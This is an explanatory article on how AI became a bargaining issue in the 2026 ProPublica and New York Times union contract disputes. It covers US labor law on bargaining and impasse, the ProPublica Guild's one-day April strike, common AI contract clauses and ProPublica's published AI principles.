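# AI in the ProPublica and New York Times union contract disputes of 2026

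## How newsroom union contracts work and how AI entered them

In 2026 the use of artificial intelligence (AI) became a sticking point in contract talks at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, and the New York Times. Staff at both belong to The NewsGuild-CWA, the largest US union of news workers. The union wanted limits on AI in a binding contract, while management at both preferred to keep most of them in company policies that it could revise. ProPublica staff went on strike for one day in April and ratified a first contract in the summer. The Times and its newsroom union were still arguing publicly in September.

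AI was one of several issues at ProPublica and the New York Times, but it had become one of the main issues across the industry. In *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, the journalist Matt Pearce (2026) ranks managers' freedom to replace media workers with software among the most contested subjects in bargaining, level with pay. He argues that a raise loses much of its value if workers cannot count on keeping their jobs.

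### Who bargains with whom

The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector unions, requires employers to bargain in good faith with the union representing their staff. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the act. According to the NLRB's guide for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, a company may still bargain hard as long as it genuinely seeks an agreement.

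Each contract covers one bargaining unit, a defined group of employees, and one employer may have several units. At the Times, the Times Guild represents about 1,500 newsroom, advertising and support staff, while about 700 engineers, designers and analysts have their own union, the Tech Guild, and their own contract. The ProPublica Guild has about 150 members, some of them on the business side. A committee negotiates for each unit, and any tentative agreement it reaches with management takes effect only if the members ratify it.

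ProPublica's union was negotiating a first contract, while the Times Guild was negotiating a renewal. In a first contract, the union has to negotiate every protection from scratch, and no deadline forces the employer to finish. About 90 editorial employees at Forbes ratified their first contract on September 1, 2026, according to The NewsGuild's *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing* (2026). The employer's power to make changes is still limited during negotiations. The NLRB ruled that a company cannot justify new unilateral changes by citing its practice of making them before the union arrived, according to the board's summary, *Board Revises Standard on Employers Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms*.

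The House passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would set a deadline for first union contracts, by 230 votes to 193, according to an August 2026 article from SHRM, the human-resources association. Under the bill, if a new union and an employer had no contract after 90 days, either could call in a federal mediator. After 30 more days without a deal, a three-person panel would write a contract that bound both sides for two years. Ryan Sears, a management-side lawyer whom SHRM interviewed, expected the bill to fail in the Senate.

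### Just cause, grievances and strike votes

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will," meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Union contracts commonly replace this with "just cause," which lets the employer discipline or dismiss a worker only for a sufficient, provable reason. The rule applies to AI use because a reporter may face discipline for using a chatbot badly. The NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* gives this as a reason to put AI training into contracts, so that members know what counts as improper use before anyone punishes them for it.

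A union that thinks the employer has broken the contract files a formal complaint called a grievance. If the two sides cannot resolve it, they go to arbitration, where a neutral outsider issues a ruling. An unfair labor practice charge instead accuses an employer or a union of breaking federal labor law. It goes to the NLRB and can take years.

The union can also put pressure on management by threatening to strike. A strike authorization vote allows the bargaining committee to call a strike but does not start one. Committees often seek the vote to influence the talks. In most contracts, the union promises not to strike while the contract is in force, so the threat is most effective before a first contract or after an old one expires.

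### What happens when a contract expires

When a union contract expires, the employer must leave most working conditions as they were until the parties sign a new agreement or reach a legal impasse. The union lawyer Andrew Strom gives an example in *The Third Circuit Reminds Us Why Courts Should Defer to Agencies*: if the old contract granted ten days of sick leave a year, the employer must keep granting ten.

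Some terms do lapse when a contract expires. The legal news service JD Supra lists arbitration clauses, no-strike clauses and management-rights clauses, which reserve certain decisions to the employer. The union regains its right to strike but can no longer take new violations to an arbitrator. It can still file unfair labor practice charges, according to *What are your rights when your contract expires*, a guide from the musicians' union Local 802 AFM, but that process is slower than arbitration.

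A clause's wording can also determine whether its protections outlast the contract. In a case Strom describes, a *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* contract guaranteed pressroom workers five shifts a week for the balance of the agreement, "ending March 31, 2017". The company laid off two of them after that date. The NLRB ruled that the guarantee had continued because the union had never clearly given it up. The federal appeals court for the region, the Third Circuit, read the phrase as an ordinary contract term and sided with the company. Strom thinks the court was wrong and warns that unions may now give up protections by accident. An AI clause with its own end date would carry the same risk, at least in the Third Circuit.

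### Impasse in law and in the news

In labor law, an impasse is the point at which an employer may temporarily stop bargaining and impose its own terms, provided they were part of what it had already offered. An employer at a valid impasse could therefore impose its last AI proposal. News reports often use the word more loosely, for any stalled negotiation.

The statute does not define the term. Judge Chung (2025), in *PG Publishing Co., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, set out the five factors that the NLRB has weighed since 1967:

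- the bargaining history
- the good faith of the parties
- the length of the negotiations
- the importance of the issues in dispute
- what both sides understood at the time about the state of the talks

Her case also came from the *Post-Gazette*, this time from its newsroom. The paper and its Guild had failed to agree on a new contract since 2017. In July 2020 the Guild offered to meet and asked for dates. The company did not reply, and a week later it declared an impasse and imposed new terms. Its proposals would have let it subcontract Guild work and set working hours on its own. The court observed that Guild members would have had more rights with no contract. The company argued that the content of an offer can never prove bad faith. Two of the five factors also favored the company, because the talks had been long and the issues were important. The NLRB still ruled against it, and the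 Third Circuit upheld the ruling in November 2025, giving special weight to bad faith.

Winning a charge at the NLRB can come too late to be of much use. The Guild filed its first charge in September 2019. When the court issued its final order more than six years later, in January 2026, the owner had already announced plans to close the paper, as Mealey's *3rd Circuit Issues Mandate Enforcing NLRB Decision In Post-Gazette Bargaining Case* (2026) notes.

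Employers sometimes prove an impasse. SHRM cites a 2025 case in which the parties had met at least 26 times over five years and the union had been on strike for three of those years. A federal appeals court called the NLRB's finding of no impasse "irrational". But the employer carries the burden of proof, and if it loses, it must undo every change it made and may owe large sums. Sears, who has taken part in more than 100 negotiations, told SHRM that impasse had come up in only a handful of them. Stalled talks mostly resume later or drag on.

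### Must an employer bargain over AI?

The duty to bargain covers wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects, but not decisions about the basic direction of the business. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained over its decision to replace unionized maintenance workers with a contractor to save on labor. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a company could close part of its operations without bargaining over the decision.

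Either precedent could apply to AI in a newsroom. A publisher that saves on salaries by having software write briefs its reporters used to write looks a lot like the employer in *Fibreboard*. A publisher that uses AI to launch a product no reporter ever made has a stronger case under the 1981 rule. Many tools do some of each. At the start of 2026, the NLRB had issued no decision on layoffs caused by AI. The NewsGuild treats any use of AI for bargaining-unit work as a mandatory subject of bargaining. Its argument is strong where software directly replaces people, but it is not settled law.

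The duty to bargain over effects is much firmer. Even when management can make a decision alone, it must negotiate over how that decision affects employees, for example over severance. Bloomberg Law (2026) reported an April ruling against Forepeak Steel, which had the right to shut down its business but still had to bargain over the consequences for its workers. The weakness of this duty is that the employer has already made the decision by the time the parties discuss its effects.

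An existing contract can narrow an employer's duty to bargain. Employers often point to a broad management-rights clause as proof that the union has already agreed to let them act alone. In December 2024 the board ruled that such a clause works only if the union gave up its right to bargain in "clear and unmistakable" terms. The ruling replaced a looser test in force since 2019, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*. In *A New NLRB Majority*, lawyers at the firm Taft expect the board's new majority to restore the looser test, though not quickly. A general clause about methods and equipment might then let an employer bring in AI without bargaining, so unions have good reason to get specific AI terms in writing.

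### Why a clause binds and a policy does not

Many newsrooms already have AI policies, some of them strict, but management writes those policies and can change them. According to the NLRB guide, an employer may not modify a contract term without the union's consent. The board applied that rule in May 2026 to a group of Texas orchestras that had altered their musicians' agreement midway through its term. Bloomberg Law reported that the union did not even have to discuss the change. A contract also normally lets the union take disputes to an arbitrator. When a company departs from its own policy, the union can sometimes object that working conditions have changed without bargaining, but at best that leads to negotiation rather than enforcement of the policy.

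A Times Guild member told The NewsGuild in an interview that management had promised not to publish text written by AI, "but they could change their minds at any moment."

Managers answer that they need this freedom. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Fighting the Machine*, 2026) that it was too soon to know where the tools would end up, and that this made commitments in a multiyear contract hard to justify. The Times's editorial principles already forbid generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but the company was reluctant to put the same rule in a contract and gave a similar reason.

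The argument has some force, and union officials partly concede it. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents Associated Press staff, compared bargaining over AI to nailing Jell-O to a wall because the technology changes again after the union thinks it has settled something. The argument is less convincing for a rule such as human review, which does not depend on what a particular tool can do.

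### How AI clauses spread

Newsroom unions began bargaining over AI in 2023, when Poynter (2023) found members organizing to keep the new tools from taking over their work. The early clauses were modest. In August 2023, staff at FT Specialist, part of the Financial Times, ratified a contract that required management to discuss any "new technology" in advance and let the union bargain over its effects. A contract at the Minnesota nonprofit MinnPost, in force from January 2024, required a human to edit and fact-check everything AI produced.

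The July 2024 agreement at Ziff Davis went further. Ziff Davis owned Mashable, Lifehacker and PC Mag, and its editorial union had about 60 members. According to Nieman Lab (2024), which reviewed the text, the three-year deal barred the company from laying off any union member or cutting anyone's base salary because of its use of generative AI. No earlier NewsGuild contract had protected both jobs and pay outright. The union had authorized a walkout for Prime Day, Amazon's sales event, when the three sites earn a lot from links in product reviews. Management settled the day before Prime Day began.

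The clause put no specific limits on which editorial tasks AI could do, so long as people with editing responsibilities directed and reviewed the work. Its protection also depends on whether AI caused the job cuts. If Ziff Davis cut staff and blamed falling advertising, the union would have to show that AI was the real reason, which could be hard to prove in a company that was both using AI and losing revenue.

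Later contracts and proposals drew on much the same stock of ideas. Most AI clauses belong to one of eight types:

- Notice: the employer tells the union before it introduces an AI tool, as ABC News must under the contract that CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights journalists at ABC* describes.
- Human oversight: people direct and edit whatever AI produces, as at Ziff Davis.
- Disclosure: the publisher labels AI content, and Nieman Lab notes that Ziff Davis must put the label inside a video or audio piece itself.
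- Byline removal: reporters may take their names off stories on which the employer used AI without their consent, a right that CJR found staff at the education site EdSource demanding.
- Job protection: the employer may not use AI to cut jobs or pay, or, in a weaker form that the Reuters Institute found at Politico, must pay higher severance if it does.
- Licensing pay: staff receive a share of what AI companies pay for their articles, which the Times Guild has sought.
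- Digital replicas: the employer may not use AI to imitate an employee's face or voice without consent.
- Committee: union and management meet regularly to discuss AI, with powers that depend on the contract.

The NewsGuild (2025) counted AI terms in more than 35 of its contracts in May 2025, 43 in September and more than 50 in December. The union's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios in July 2026 that the number was between 85 and 90 (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026), more than double the count 14 months earlier. The union counts any contract with an explicit AI provision, whether the provision forbids layoffs or merely creates a committee. The tally excludes contracts negotiated by other unions, such as the Writers Guild of America East's contract with ABC News.

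### The mood in February 2026

Unions were already campaigning over AI when 2026 began. In December 2025 the NewsGuild ran a national week of protest under the slogan "News, Not Slop". NABET-CWA's *Fighting Back Against AI “Slop”* recounts that the week opened with news that Politico's journalists had won an arbitration over AI tools. In February the union at the *Sacramento Bee* ratified a contract with AI provisions, and ProPublica staff held practice pickets.

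Publishers, by contrast, were being encouraged to use more AI. Aspen Digital (2026), a program that works with local newsrooms, asked in its February newsletter whether publishers were missing the AI revolution, and reported that speakers at its Local News Summit had pressed news leaders to move beyond pilot projects. The editor of the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* had already done so, and that month he publicly defended his newsroom's use of an AI rewrite specialist. In that job, AI helps write stories from the material reporters gather, and writing was the part of the work that many union members most wanted to keep.

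## ProPublica: from practice pickets to a one-day strike

ProPublica's staff began rehearsing for a strike in February 2026, after more than two years of negotiating a first contract. They had formed their union in June 2023 with the support of more than 97% of eligible employees, according to The STAND's *ProPublica Guild ready to strike* (2026). ProPublica voluntarily recognized the union that August, without a government-run election, and talks began in December.

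The talks had lasted 28 months when the strike began. Other first contracts have taken longer. Forbes staff waited four years for theirs, and journalists at the *Austin American-Statesman* had been negotiating for three years when they went on strike in April 2024, as Poynter (2024) reported. The ProPublica Guild blamed the delay on management, and in particular on its outside law firm, Kauff, McGuire & Margolis, which the Guild accused of making a name for itself by weakening job protections for journalists.

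### Pledges, practice pickets and a vote

In early February, more than 80% of the unit signed a pledge saying they were prepared to strike unless ProPublica agreed to a fair contract, according to *Ready to Strike*, a notice from the New York City Central Labor Council. Such a pledge has no legal force, but organizers use it to measure their support before risking a formal vote and to show that support to management.

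The practice pickets followed around mid-February, outside ProPublica's offices in New York, Washington, Chicago and Austin. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's national president, joined the Washington picket on February 11. Hoodline's *ProPublica Staff Hit Manhattan Sidewalk In Strike Rehearsal Showdown* (2026) compared the New York event to a dress rehearsal. Members picket briefly and then go back to work, which lets organizers find out who will turn up. The main audience is management, and NABET-CWA's *ProPublica NewsGuild Members Are Ready To Strike* said the purpose was to show managers that staff were serious.

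About 140 employees stopped work for one hour on a Wednesday afternoon, according to Hell Gate's *ProPublica Workers Demand Accountability—From Their Own Bosses*. That was nearly the whole unit, so the figure probably includes people outside New York. The union later called the April strike the first work stoppage in ProPublica's history, so it evidently did not count the one-hour stoppage.

The Guild set up a fund for members who could not afford to lose a day's pay by striking. If the dispute ended without a strike, the Guild planned to give what was left to other journalists' strike funds and organizing drives.

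The union held its formal strike authorization vote in late March. Turnout was 99%, and 92% voted yes, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike* (2026). In a unit of about 150 people, that is roughly 137 votes in favor and a dozen against. CJR reported that the vote authorized five days of strikes, so the bargaining committee could call a one-day strike and hold the other four days in reserve.

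### What the two sides disagreed about

Four main issues were still open in April: just cause, layoffs, pay and AI.

In arguing for just cause, the Guild said ProPublica's disciplinary system was arbitrary. It accused managers of using "performance improvement plans", which are meant to help struggling employees improve, as a pretext for dismissal. It also argued that staff would raise concerns about the journalism more freely if managers needed a good reason to fire them. In February the Guild said management had rejected just cause. By April the dispute seems to have been over wording, since a ProPublica spokesperson told Poynter (2026) that the company's just-cause proposal mirrored the contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker.

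The Guild wanted seniority to help decide who would be laid off, which normally means that the newest employees leave first. It saw this as a necessary addition to just cause, because a manager who lacked grounds to fire someone could otherwise include that person in a layoff. Employers commonly object that seniority rules stop them from keeping the people whose skills they need most.

ProPublica responded publicly that it had never laid anyone off in 18 years, as a spokesperson told Scott for the Washington Post report *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*. Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on the union's bargaining committee, acknowledged that record but did not expect it to last. He told Poynter that layoffs were a reality of modern journalism and that he was not naive enough to rule them out while the industry was turning to AI. Before joining ProPublica, Olalde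 helped unionize *The Desert Sun* in Palm Springs, California, which belonged to the newspaper chain Gannett, now called USA Today Co.

The Guild also wanted the rules in writing because of an informal promise about layoffs. According to The STAND, management had repeatedly promised staff, job candidates and donors that it would draw on its large reserve fund to avoid layoffs if fundraising fell, but refused when the Guild asked to put that promise in the contract. A nonprofit has some reason to be careful about committing its reserves, since it cannot know how long a fall in donations will last or what else it may need the money for. But staff would need the promise only in a bad year, when management could easily drop an informal one.

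The Guild wanted general raises that kept up with the cost of living, and it wanted to make pay fairer within ProPublica by narrowing two gaps. Business-side employees tended to earn less than journalists, and many of them had to live in New York City. Reporters on local teams tended to earn less than those on national teams.

The Guild wanted a commitment that ProPublica would not replace jobs with AI, a say in how the newsroom used it, and labels telling readers when it had been used.

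### Management's account

ProPublica's leaders said little publicly about why the talks had taken so long. The explanation they gave matched Tyson Evans's argument that it was too soon to make firm commitments on AI. Alexis Stephens, ProPublica's director of communications, added that the company would rather explore how AI tools could free up time for investigative reporting.

On the other issues, management said that its salaries and benefits already exceeded those of many other news organizations, and that a first contract would cement them. A spokesperson told TheWrap, in *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*, that management's proposals resembled those at The Atlantic, The New Yorker and the New York Times. Stephens told Sato (2026), in *Unionized ProPublica staff are on strike over AI, layoffs, and wages*, that other NewsGuild units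 had accepted what ProPublica was offering on the remaining issues.

For the union, Olalde pointed instead to Grist and CalMatters, two nonprofit newsrooms that he said had agreed to stronger protections than ProPublica had. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, also cited CalMatters, whose 2025 contract bars the company from replacing any employee's position with AI. Management's comparison and the union's can both be accurate, because an employer's offer on discipline or pay may be typical of a large magazine while its offer on AI falls short of what a smaller nonprofit has signed.

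Olalde told Poynter that he much preferred dealing with ProPublica to dealing with his former employer, and that ProPublica was not fighting the union on wages and benefits as the chain had. But he complained that ProPublica's positions on AI and job protection looked much like those of a for-profit chain.

### The strike on April 8

On Monday, April 6, the Guild filed a charge with the NLRB over an AI policy that ProPublica had introduced in March. Schleuss wrote to the company the next day, urging it to agree to contract language on AI. On Wednesday, April 8, the staff walked out for 24 hours.

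The NewsGuild of New York's *On Strike* (2026) announced picket lines in New York, Chicago and Washington. Hell Gate's *ProPublica's One-Day Strike Against AI* reported that dozens of employees picketed outside the SoHo headquarters in New York from nine to five. They marched around Scabby the Rat, the inflatable rat that American unions set up outside employers during disputes, and chanted that AI could not replace them. About a dozen people picketed in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. The reporter Jeremy Kohler traveled from St. Louis to join the Chicago line. He told The Objective, a nonprofit newsroom that covers journalism, about pay gaps between teams and regions, and said he wanted people, not software, to produce ProPublica's work.

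### The digital picket line

Most of ProPublica's readers never go near its offices, so the Guild also asked them to respect a digital picket line by staying off ProPublica's website and social media accounts for 24 hours. Sato noted that the request also covered ProPublica stories on other platforms and on the sites of partner organizations. This matters because ProPublica publishes many of its investigations jointly with others. In its strike notice, *ProPublica is on strike*, the Guild asked supporters to tell management that they would not cross the line.

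Tucker edits The STAND, which belongs to the labor movement in Washington State. Every morning she goes through dozens of publications and emails a selection of stories to thousands of subscribers. In *Support ProPublica Guild, ready to strike for AI safeguards* (2026), she said she would leave out ProPublica's stories during a strike, and she told ProPublica's president so in advance.

Neither side appears to have released traffic figures for April 8, so the effect on readership is unknown. Reporters recorded only one disruption, and it was small. Union members who had been due to speak on a virtual panel about a ProPublica database of political appointees' disclosures did not take part.

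A one-day strike was unlikely to affect ProPublica's output much, because its investigations can take months and a reporter can make up a lost day. A strike is more visible at a broadcaster. When more than 2,000 employees of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation called a 24-hour strike two weeks earlier, the broadcaster had to fill live slots with recorded programs, according to Newstalk ZB's *Australia’s public broadcaster hit by staff walkout* (2026).

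A reader boycott also costs a donor-funded newsroom little money. The ProPublica Guild had no equivalent of the Prime Day walkout the Ziff Davis union had threatened. But the guild could embarrass an organization that asks the public to fund reporting that holds the powerful to account. Its petition and letter-writing campaigns drew thousands of supporters, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*. That pressure probably mattered more than any page views lost on April 8.

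### How much of the strike was about AI

The history of the campaign suggests that AI played a smaller role in the strike than press coverage implied. Many reports led with AI. Scott wrote that it was central to the dispute, and Hell Gate's headline called the walkout a strike "against AI".

AI was not a major part of the union's 2023 launch statement, according to The Objective's *Workers at nation's largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike* (2026). It became more important as newsrooms, including ProPublica, adopted AI tools. In 2025, ProPublica joined a fellowship program to explore using AI to sort reader tips. In February 2026, The STAND still listed AI last among the Guild's grievances, after discipline, layoffs and the reserve fund. By then, a month before ProPublica's AI policy took effect, more than 80% of the unit had pledged to strike.

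The policy did give the union a new argument and a legal reason to strike. A photograph in *The Journalists Striking Over AI* (Muldowney, 2026) shows picket signs in New York that read "On ULP Strike", where ULP stands for unfair labor practice. Under federal law, an employer may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay, but not for workers who strike over the employer's breach of labor law. The Guild alleged that ProPublica had committed such a breach by imposing the AI policy without bargaining. Management called the union's complaints about the policy unfounded, and if the NLRB had agreed, the strikers would have lost this protection. The signs do not prove that AI was the strikers' main motive, because a strike can qualify for the protection even when an unfair labor practice is only one of its causes.

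In March, the NewsGuild's announcement of the vote listed job security first among the union's complaints and AI second. On the day of the strike, the New York local listed AI first, but the Guild's own notice to readers kept the March order.

The strikers also did not say that ProPublica was about to replace them with software. Agnel Philip, a data reporter who chairs the unit, told CJR that ProPublica had so far been conservative with AI. Kirsten Berg, a reporter on the Washington picket line, told Scott she had faith that the outlet was not trying to replace reporters. Katie Campbell, another Guild member, told Sato that colleagues differed on AI and that some welcomed it for tedious work. Reporters had already used it to find nonprofits that had removed language about diversity from their public statements.

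Members worried that a first contract would fix the rules for several years, and they wanted a say before management's intentions or the tools changed. On that reading, the demand about AI was largely about job security, and the two are hard to separate. AI was probably the main influence on the strike's timing and the attention it received, but members were ready to strike because of the longer argument over discipline, layoffs and pay.

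### Was it the first US newsroom strike over AI?

Tucker wrote on April 7 that a walkout would be the first newsroom strike over AI in the United States. NationofChange's *ProPublica journalists strike over AI policy* (2026) credits Nieman Lab with a similar description, the first US newsroom strike over AI protections. The Objective more cautiously described it as the first US work stoppage "called in part over guardrails around generative AI". CJR limited the claim to major news organizations and noted that AI was one concern among several. Muldowney made the broadest claim, calling the strikers the first journalists to take strike action over AI provisions, without limiting it to the United States.

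The broad versions of the claim are wrong, because hundreds of Gannett journalists in eight states walked out in June 2023. Those at the *Democrat and Chronicle* in Rochester, New York, listed protection from the misuse of AI among their demands, according to WBUF's *Journalists On Strike in This New York City*.

The Rochester staff struck again in April 2024, without an end date, while their colleagues at the *Austin American-Statesman* held a shorter strike. Poynter reported at the time that both unions wanted protection against the use of AI to replace journalists' jobs. The Rochester demand covered AI "in the generation of news coverage", according to Rochester Business Journal's *Striking Rochester D&C journalists demand ‘living wage’ from Gannett* (2024). This demand concerns generative AI, so it also contradicts The Objective's narrower wording.

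AI was an issue even in the last hours of the Rochester strike. America's Newspapers' *Gannett's new contract language around AI unsettles local union* reports that on April 24 union members noticed an unexpected change to the AI clause in Gannett's draft contract. That afternoon the union said it had found changes it had never agreed to and had lost faith in the company's willingness to bargain. The two dozen strikers went back to work without a contract after nearly three weeks on strike, according to WXXI News' *Unionized journalists at the Democrat and Chronicle will return to work* (2024). Gannett replied that it was always prepared to negotiate in good faith and accused the union's leaders of creating "a circus of false narratives".

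Journalists abroad had also struck over AI. Staff at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation wanted better pay and protection against losing their jobs to AI. Italian journalists held a national strike on November 28, 2025, over a contract that had expired more than ten years earlier, and wanted the new one to address AI, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Journalists hold a national strike on November 28th over their contracts*.

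CJR's version is the most defensible, though it depends on what counts as a major news organization. Gannett was the largest newspaper publisher in the country, but its Rochester newsroom had only about two dozen journalists. ProPublica had won eight Pulitzer Prizes and had a national audience. AI was also more prominent in the ProPublica dispute than in the Gannett strikes, which were mainly about wages and staffing. The April 8 walkout was arguably the first strike at a prominent national newsroom in the United States in which AI was a leading issue.

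The strike ended after 24 hours without a deal, and the talks went on until the summer.

Other newspaper staff have since gone on strike with AI among the issues in their talks. Journalists at three papers in and around Skagit County, Washington, walked out for three days in late July 2026 and ratified a two-year contract on September 4, according to *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* (Fletcher, 2026). Their employer, Adams MultiMedia, can still change its rules on AI, but it must now tell the union when it does and negotiate over the effects if the union asks. Cameron Martinez, a reporter at the *Skagit Valley Herald*, called the result a good compromise but said he had hoped for something more solid.

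## ProPublica: the AI terms the union sought and the contract it won

When ProPublica's staff walked out in April 2026, the ProPublica Guild wanted a contract that banned layoffs caused by AI, gave staff a say over new AI tools and let employees refuse to use a tool on professional grounds. Management had offered extra severance instead of the layoff ban and rejected the other two proposals. It had also published AI principles that it could revise on its own. The contract that members ratified on July 31 requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy and sets up an AI committee. The union's account of the deal does not mention a layoff ban or a right to refuse tools.

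### The layoff ban and the severance offer

Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), a newsletter from late March, listed a ban on AI-related layoffs first among the strike demands. Jon Schleuss wrote to ProPublica in the week of the strike to ask for wider contract language, "prohibiting any potential for artificial intelligence to replace journalists and other workers", according to People's World's *AI used against Associated Press and ProPublica journalists*.

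The difference would matter when someone left voluntarily. If a copy editor quit, ProPublica could leave the job empty and give the work to software without violating a ban on layoffs. A ban on replacement could prevent that.

Management responded by offering expanded severance for AI-related layoffs, according to the Nieman Lab reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *First US Newsroom Strike For AI Protections Staged by ProPublica's Journalists*. On the day of the strike, The NewsGuild of New York accused management of rejecting "any restrictions on replacing jobs with AI". Both accounts can be true, because severance makes a layoff more expensive but doesn't prohibit it.

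Neither side seems to have published the size of the offer, but a rough calculation shows why a union might think severance too weak. For an employee earning $75,000 a year, the lowest salary under the new contract, six extra months of severance would cost ProPublica $37,500, which it would recover within six months by no longer paying the salary. Severance appeals to management because the cost is known and limited, and because it leaves management free to reorganize.

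Either clause, like the one at Ziff Davis, would apply only if AI had caused the layoff. An employer would have more reason to hide the cause under a ban, where admitting it would mean a breach of contract, than under a severance clause, where it would mean a few months' extra pay.

### A say over new tools and a right to refuse them

Mark Olalde, one of the union's negotiators, told Poynter that the union wanted a say in how, why and when ProPublica introduced AI. The union also proposed to bargain over AI issues as they arose, which would have allowed bargaining over AI to continue after the contract took effect.

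The Guild had already campaigned for such a right with other unions. In 2025, 17 unions at nonprofit newsrooms, including ProPublica's, pressed for common rules on generative AI, drawing on the language of unions at Grist and CalMatters. The Objective lists their demands:

- a continuing right to bargain over how the newsroom introduces generative AI
- no layoffs because of it
- no monitoring of how staff use AI tools
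- a policy on editorial integrity and disclosure
- union consent, and payment, before the employer licenses published work for AI training

The public argument at ProPublica was about bargaining rights, layoffs and disclosure. It is unclear whether the Guild also pressed the points on monitoring and licensing in negotiations.

The most specific proposal was the right to refuse. Olalde wanted members to be able to turn down an AI tool without facing discipline if they believed in good faith that it would put errors into their work, slow them down or break ProPublica's own ethics guidelines. The belief would only have to be honest, so the clause would protect an editor who misjudged a tool, but not one who disliked AI and used accuracy as an excuse.

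An employer could accept some of these grounds more easily than others. The ethics ground would only hold managers to their own rules, and the accuracy ground is close to a journalist's existing duty to check facts. The workflow ground is much broader, since almost any new software slows people down for the first few weeks. Managers also usually regard decisions about how work gets done as theirs.

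Management ruled out both the protection from discipline and the continuing right to bargain, according to Olalde's account in Muldowney. He told Poynter that by then the union had made "concession after concession" on AI.

### Management's argument that it was too soon

ProPublica continued to argue publicly that it was too soon to know how AI would affect its work, and said it did not want to "make promises we can't responsibly keep". A spokesperson also told Poynter that some of the union's proposals were difficult to accept because AI was advancing so quickly.

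It is reasonable to object to a layoff ban in a four-year contract, because an organization that depends on donations might need to cut costs in 2029 for reasons nobody can foresee now. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist four years before members ratified the contract.

The argument is weaker against the proposal to bargain over AI issues as they arise. This did not require management to predict anything, and it offered a way to deal with the uncertainty management described. Management may have had other reasons to refuse, such as the delay if every new tool led to another round of talks, but it gave none in its public statement.

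The Guild replied that it was not trying to keep AI out. Olalde told Scott that members wanted to use technology ethically and efficiently while keeping their work accurate. J. David McSwane, who covers civil rights, told Scott that AI could be an effective reporting tool but he wanted skilled people to stay in control of it. He added that AI could not knock on someone's door, as he often does.

### The principles ProPublica published in March

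Management was more willing to make promises to readers. In March, ProPublica published a page of AI principles on its website. It described how the newsroom had already used AI: to examine grants that a Republican senator had flagged as "woke", to transcribe recordings and to look for connections in documents. The page set out five principles:

- Accountability: staff review any work that involves AI and hold it to the usual editorial standards.
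- Verification: journalists treat AI output as unverified source material and check the facts independently.
- Transparency: ProPublica tells readers when AI has played a meaningful role in reporting a story.
- Integrity: the newsroom does not use AI to make or alter images, audio or video in misleading ways, and AI does not replace journalists' original reporting, analysis and judgment.
- Privacy and security: staff handle confidential material only in secure systems and take care to keep confidential source documents out of public AI tools that could expose them.

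Olalde told Scott that the Guild agreed with the principles but wanted them in the contract. The Guild also objected that they included nothing on job protection, workers' input or bargaining, an omission Olalde described to Poynter as "a glaring hole".

He also told Sato the guidelines were "a little bit squishy". He said there was a general agreement that ProPublica was not using AI to write or to create photos and videos at that point, but the company had put nothing in writing beyond what was on its website. The published principles support his complaint as it applies to AI-written stories. They directly restrict images, audio and video, but they would let AI draft a story as long as journalists did the reporting and analysis and staff reviewed the draft. ProPublica also said it would update the principles as the technology changed.

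ProPublica's *Code of Ethics* includes a shorter version of the same rules. Employees must read the code every year and confirm in writing that they have done so. Breaking it can lead to dismissal, so staff could lose their jobs over AI rules that their union had not negotiated.

### The charge and the duty to bargain

On April 6, the union filed an unfair labor practice charge accusing ProPublica of imposing its AI policy from March 13 without bargaining. According to People's World, the union argued that ProPublica had to bargain over any policy that applied across the board. The case fell under section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act, which covers refusals to bargain.

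ProPublica told Poynter that it had sent the principles to the union's bargaining committee before publication and that the committee had "offered no meaningful edits". Olalde said the union had never had the power to change the policy or bargain over it. An employer that gives a union proper notice can sometimes argue that the union passed up its chance to bargain. That defense fails if management had already decided and was only showing the union the result.

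ProPublica also had a defense that most employers lack, because news organizations have some freedom to set ethics rules without bargaining. The law on this comes from a dispute at the *Mercury*, a newspaper in Pottstown, Pennsylvania. In April 1974 its publisher posted a code of ethics that told staff to accept nothing of value from outsiders and to avoid second jobs, political involvement and community service that compromised their integrity. Any employee who broke it could be disciplined. The publisher cited Watergate as one reason for the code and said that management had the right to set ethical standards. When the local Guild asked to bargain, the paper refused.

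The NLRB decided in 1977 that the paper had to bargain over the penalties but not over the ethics rules themselves. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that division in *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980). Judge Harold Greene wrote that a penalty could not sensibly be separated from the rule it enforced. He also rejected the paper's claim that the First Amendment gave it an absolute right to impose the rules, and the union's claim that the paper had to bargain over all of them.

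Greene compared a newspaper's editorial integrity to a manufacturer's machinery and accepted that a publisher needs some freedom to protect that integrity. But he told the NLRB to weigh how much each rule mattered to the paper against how much it intruded on employees. A publisher could more easily justify a ban on accepting gifts meant to influence coverage than a ban on accepting baseball tickets that a team hands out widely. Rules for reporters might also make no sense for maintenance workers.

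The board set out its test seven years later, in the NLRB's *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987). It presumes that an employer must bargain over any rule that can lead to discipline. A publisher can escape that duty only if the rule meets all of these conditions:

- It protects the core purposes of the publication.
- Its wording is narrow and clear.
- It covers only the employees to whom it needs to apply.

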